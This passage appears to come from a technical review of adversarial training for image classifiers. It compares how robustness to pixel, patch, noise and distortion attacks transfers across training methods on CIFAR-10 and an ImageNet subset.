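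The table gives accuracy in percent under the combined attack. The CIFAR-10 row uses the strongest single attack instead, so accuracy under the combined attack may be slightly lower than shown.

| Attack | Pixels changed | No defense | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on the same shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one row | 32 | 1.0 | 54.6 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10, two 3×3 patches | 18 | 1.7 | 46.7 | 72.3 |
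| CIFAR-10, one 5×5 patch | 25 | 1.7 | 26.7 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet subset, one row | 224 | 5.2 | 65.8 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet subset, two 10×10 patches | 200 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet subset, one 14×14 patch | 196 | 1.7 | 14.6 | 39.6 |

How well robustness extends to another attack clearly depends on that attack's shape. On the ImageNet subset, a row and a 14×14 patch change about the same number of pixels, but the model trained on scattered pixels scored 65.8% under the row and 14.6% under the patch. Patches are also harder to defend against in general, since even the models trained on them scored far lower than the model trained on rows.

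The scattered-pixel training attack probably rarely produced compact blocks, although its budget of 120 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,200 on the ImageNet subset was large enough for every shape in the table.

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025), a follow-up with two of the same authors, helps explain why the search matters so much. With the basic training method, shortening the training attack from 20 steps to one reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 36.2% to 0.0%. The paper attributes this failure to which pixels the attack chose, not to how much it changed them.

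Zhong and colleagues also found that the loss changes much more abruptly in scattered-pixel training than in L∞, L2 or L1 training. A tiny update to the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful, which abruptly changes the direction in which the developer should adjust the weights. Smoothing the loss, partly by replacing all-or-nothing labels with probabilities, brought one-step training to 63.0%. They left patches to future work. A single patch has far fewer possible positions than a set of scattered pixels, so these abrupt changes may be less of a problem in patch training.

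### Adding defenses as new attacks appear

Developers often learn about an attack only after they have deployed a model. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies a defense in which the developer trains the model on known attacks, then briefly fine-tunes it whenever a new one appears.

They added a regularizer that limits how far an attack can move the model's output from its value on the clean image. Its justification is a bound on the difference in loss between two attacks:

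L₁ − L₂ ≤ M(D₁ + D₂) + a sampling term

D₁ and D₂ are the average largest distances that the two attacks can move the output, and M limits how fast the loss changes with the output. The bound doesn't require either attack to contain the other, so it applies directly to noise and patches. But one of the distances would still be how far the patch can move the output, which training on noise does not control.

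On CIFAR-10, the model was fine-tuned on four attacks introduced one at a time, with ten passes through the data for each new attack. The table gives accuracy without and then with the regularizer, for runs where each stage trained only on the newest attack.

| Latest training attack | L2 noise | Spatial distortion | L∞ noise | Recoloring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 noise | 69.7 / 69.8 | 2.1 / 48.2 | 28.4 / 34.0 | 44.9 / 65.5 |
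| Spatial distortion | 45.5 / 62.2 | 54.5 / 61.5 | 6.1 / 21.4 | 42.0 / 70.9 |
| L∞ noise | 70.5 / 69.2 | 11.2 / 47.3 | 41.6 / 42.1 | 63.5 / 68.6 |
| Recoloring | 66.5 / 61.6 | 3.9 / 25.8 | 29.6 / 27.4 | 69.0 / 69.3 |

Without the regularizer, training on spatial distortion lowered the model's score under L2 noise by 24 points. Training on L∞ noise then recovered all 24 points, even though it included no L2 attacks, but it also removed most of the protection against distortion. By the end, the model scored 3.9% under distortion, close to its initial score. The regularizer slowed this forgetting but did not stop it.

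Continuing to train on old attacks worked better. Dai and colleagues chose one known attack for each batch, favoring those that caused the most errors. Union accuracy after all four attacks was 34.9% with the regularizer and 29.4% without it. MAX training from scratch reached 37.4% but took 61 hours in total instead of 27. Training from scratch also did better than fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

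None of the 12 attack types in the study was a patch. Still, the forgetting makes it more plausible that PBCAT's patch-only version lost robustness that its L∞-trained backbone already had.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports a similar imbalance for semantic attacks, a group that includes natural-looking corruptions of an image. Lp training improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced Lp robustness. This imbalance may come partly from the study's use of an L∞-trained model as its starting point, since that model had much more Lp robustness to lose than semantic robustness.

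### Specific attacks or families of attacks

Adversarial training sometimes confers robustness to attacks the model did not train on. L1 training gave 53.4% accuracy under L∞ noise, L∞ training restored robustness to L2 noise, and Lo and Patel's ROA training gave 54.0% accuracy under adversarial framing. These results don't fit the reading that a model learns to resist only the attack it trains on, though the failures to transfer between rotations and noise, and between scattered pixels and patches, fit it well.

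A second reading is that robustness extends within families of similar attacks. This explains the first two rounds of fine-tuning in the continual-training experiment, when accuracy under L2 and L∞ noise moved together and accuracy under spatial distortion moved in the opposite direction. It does not explain the last round, on recoloring, when accuracy fell under all three. Lo and Patel proposed two such families for video, one containing noise and scattered pixels and the other containing rectangles and frames.

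It is hard to decide in advance which attacks count as similar. Scattered-pixel attacks and patches both change few pixels by large amounts, but on video the scattered-pixel attacks behaved like noise. Rectangles and face masks are both conspicuous local changes, yet training on rectangles often failed against masks. If researchers group attacks only after seeing the results, they cannot use this interpretation to predict what will happen with a new attack.

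Robustness often transfers better in one direction than the other, so the similarity between two attacks can't fully explain it. L1 training helped much more against L∞ noise than L∞ training did against L1 noise. Training on rectangles (ROA) helped against frames, but training on frames did almost nothing against rectangles. Robustness carries over when the changes a model makes to resist one attack also limit the other. For example, a model that ignores the edges of an image can resist a fixed border but not a rectangle elsewhere.

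On the amended reading, L∞ training should help somewhat against patches, because it makes a model less sensitive to changes in its pixels generally, but not much, because the training never includes a large change in one place. Croce and Hein's gains of 13 to 21 points on ImageNet are consistent with this. L∞ training gained a similar 19 points against L1 noise, which can also concentrate large changes in a few pixels, but the data sets and attacks differ too much for a close comparison.

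Training on one attack reduces robustness to another mainly when the model already has some. Undefended models usually score near zero under a strong attack, so they cannot get much worse. Wu and colleagues' small universal patches were an exception. The undefended face model scored 81% under them, and the L∞-trained model scored 48%. When a developer fine-tunes a public L∞-trained model on patches, the larger risk is losing its robustness to adversarial noise, so it is sensible to keep that noise in the training.
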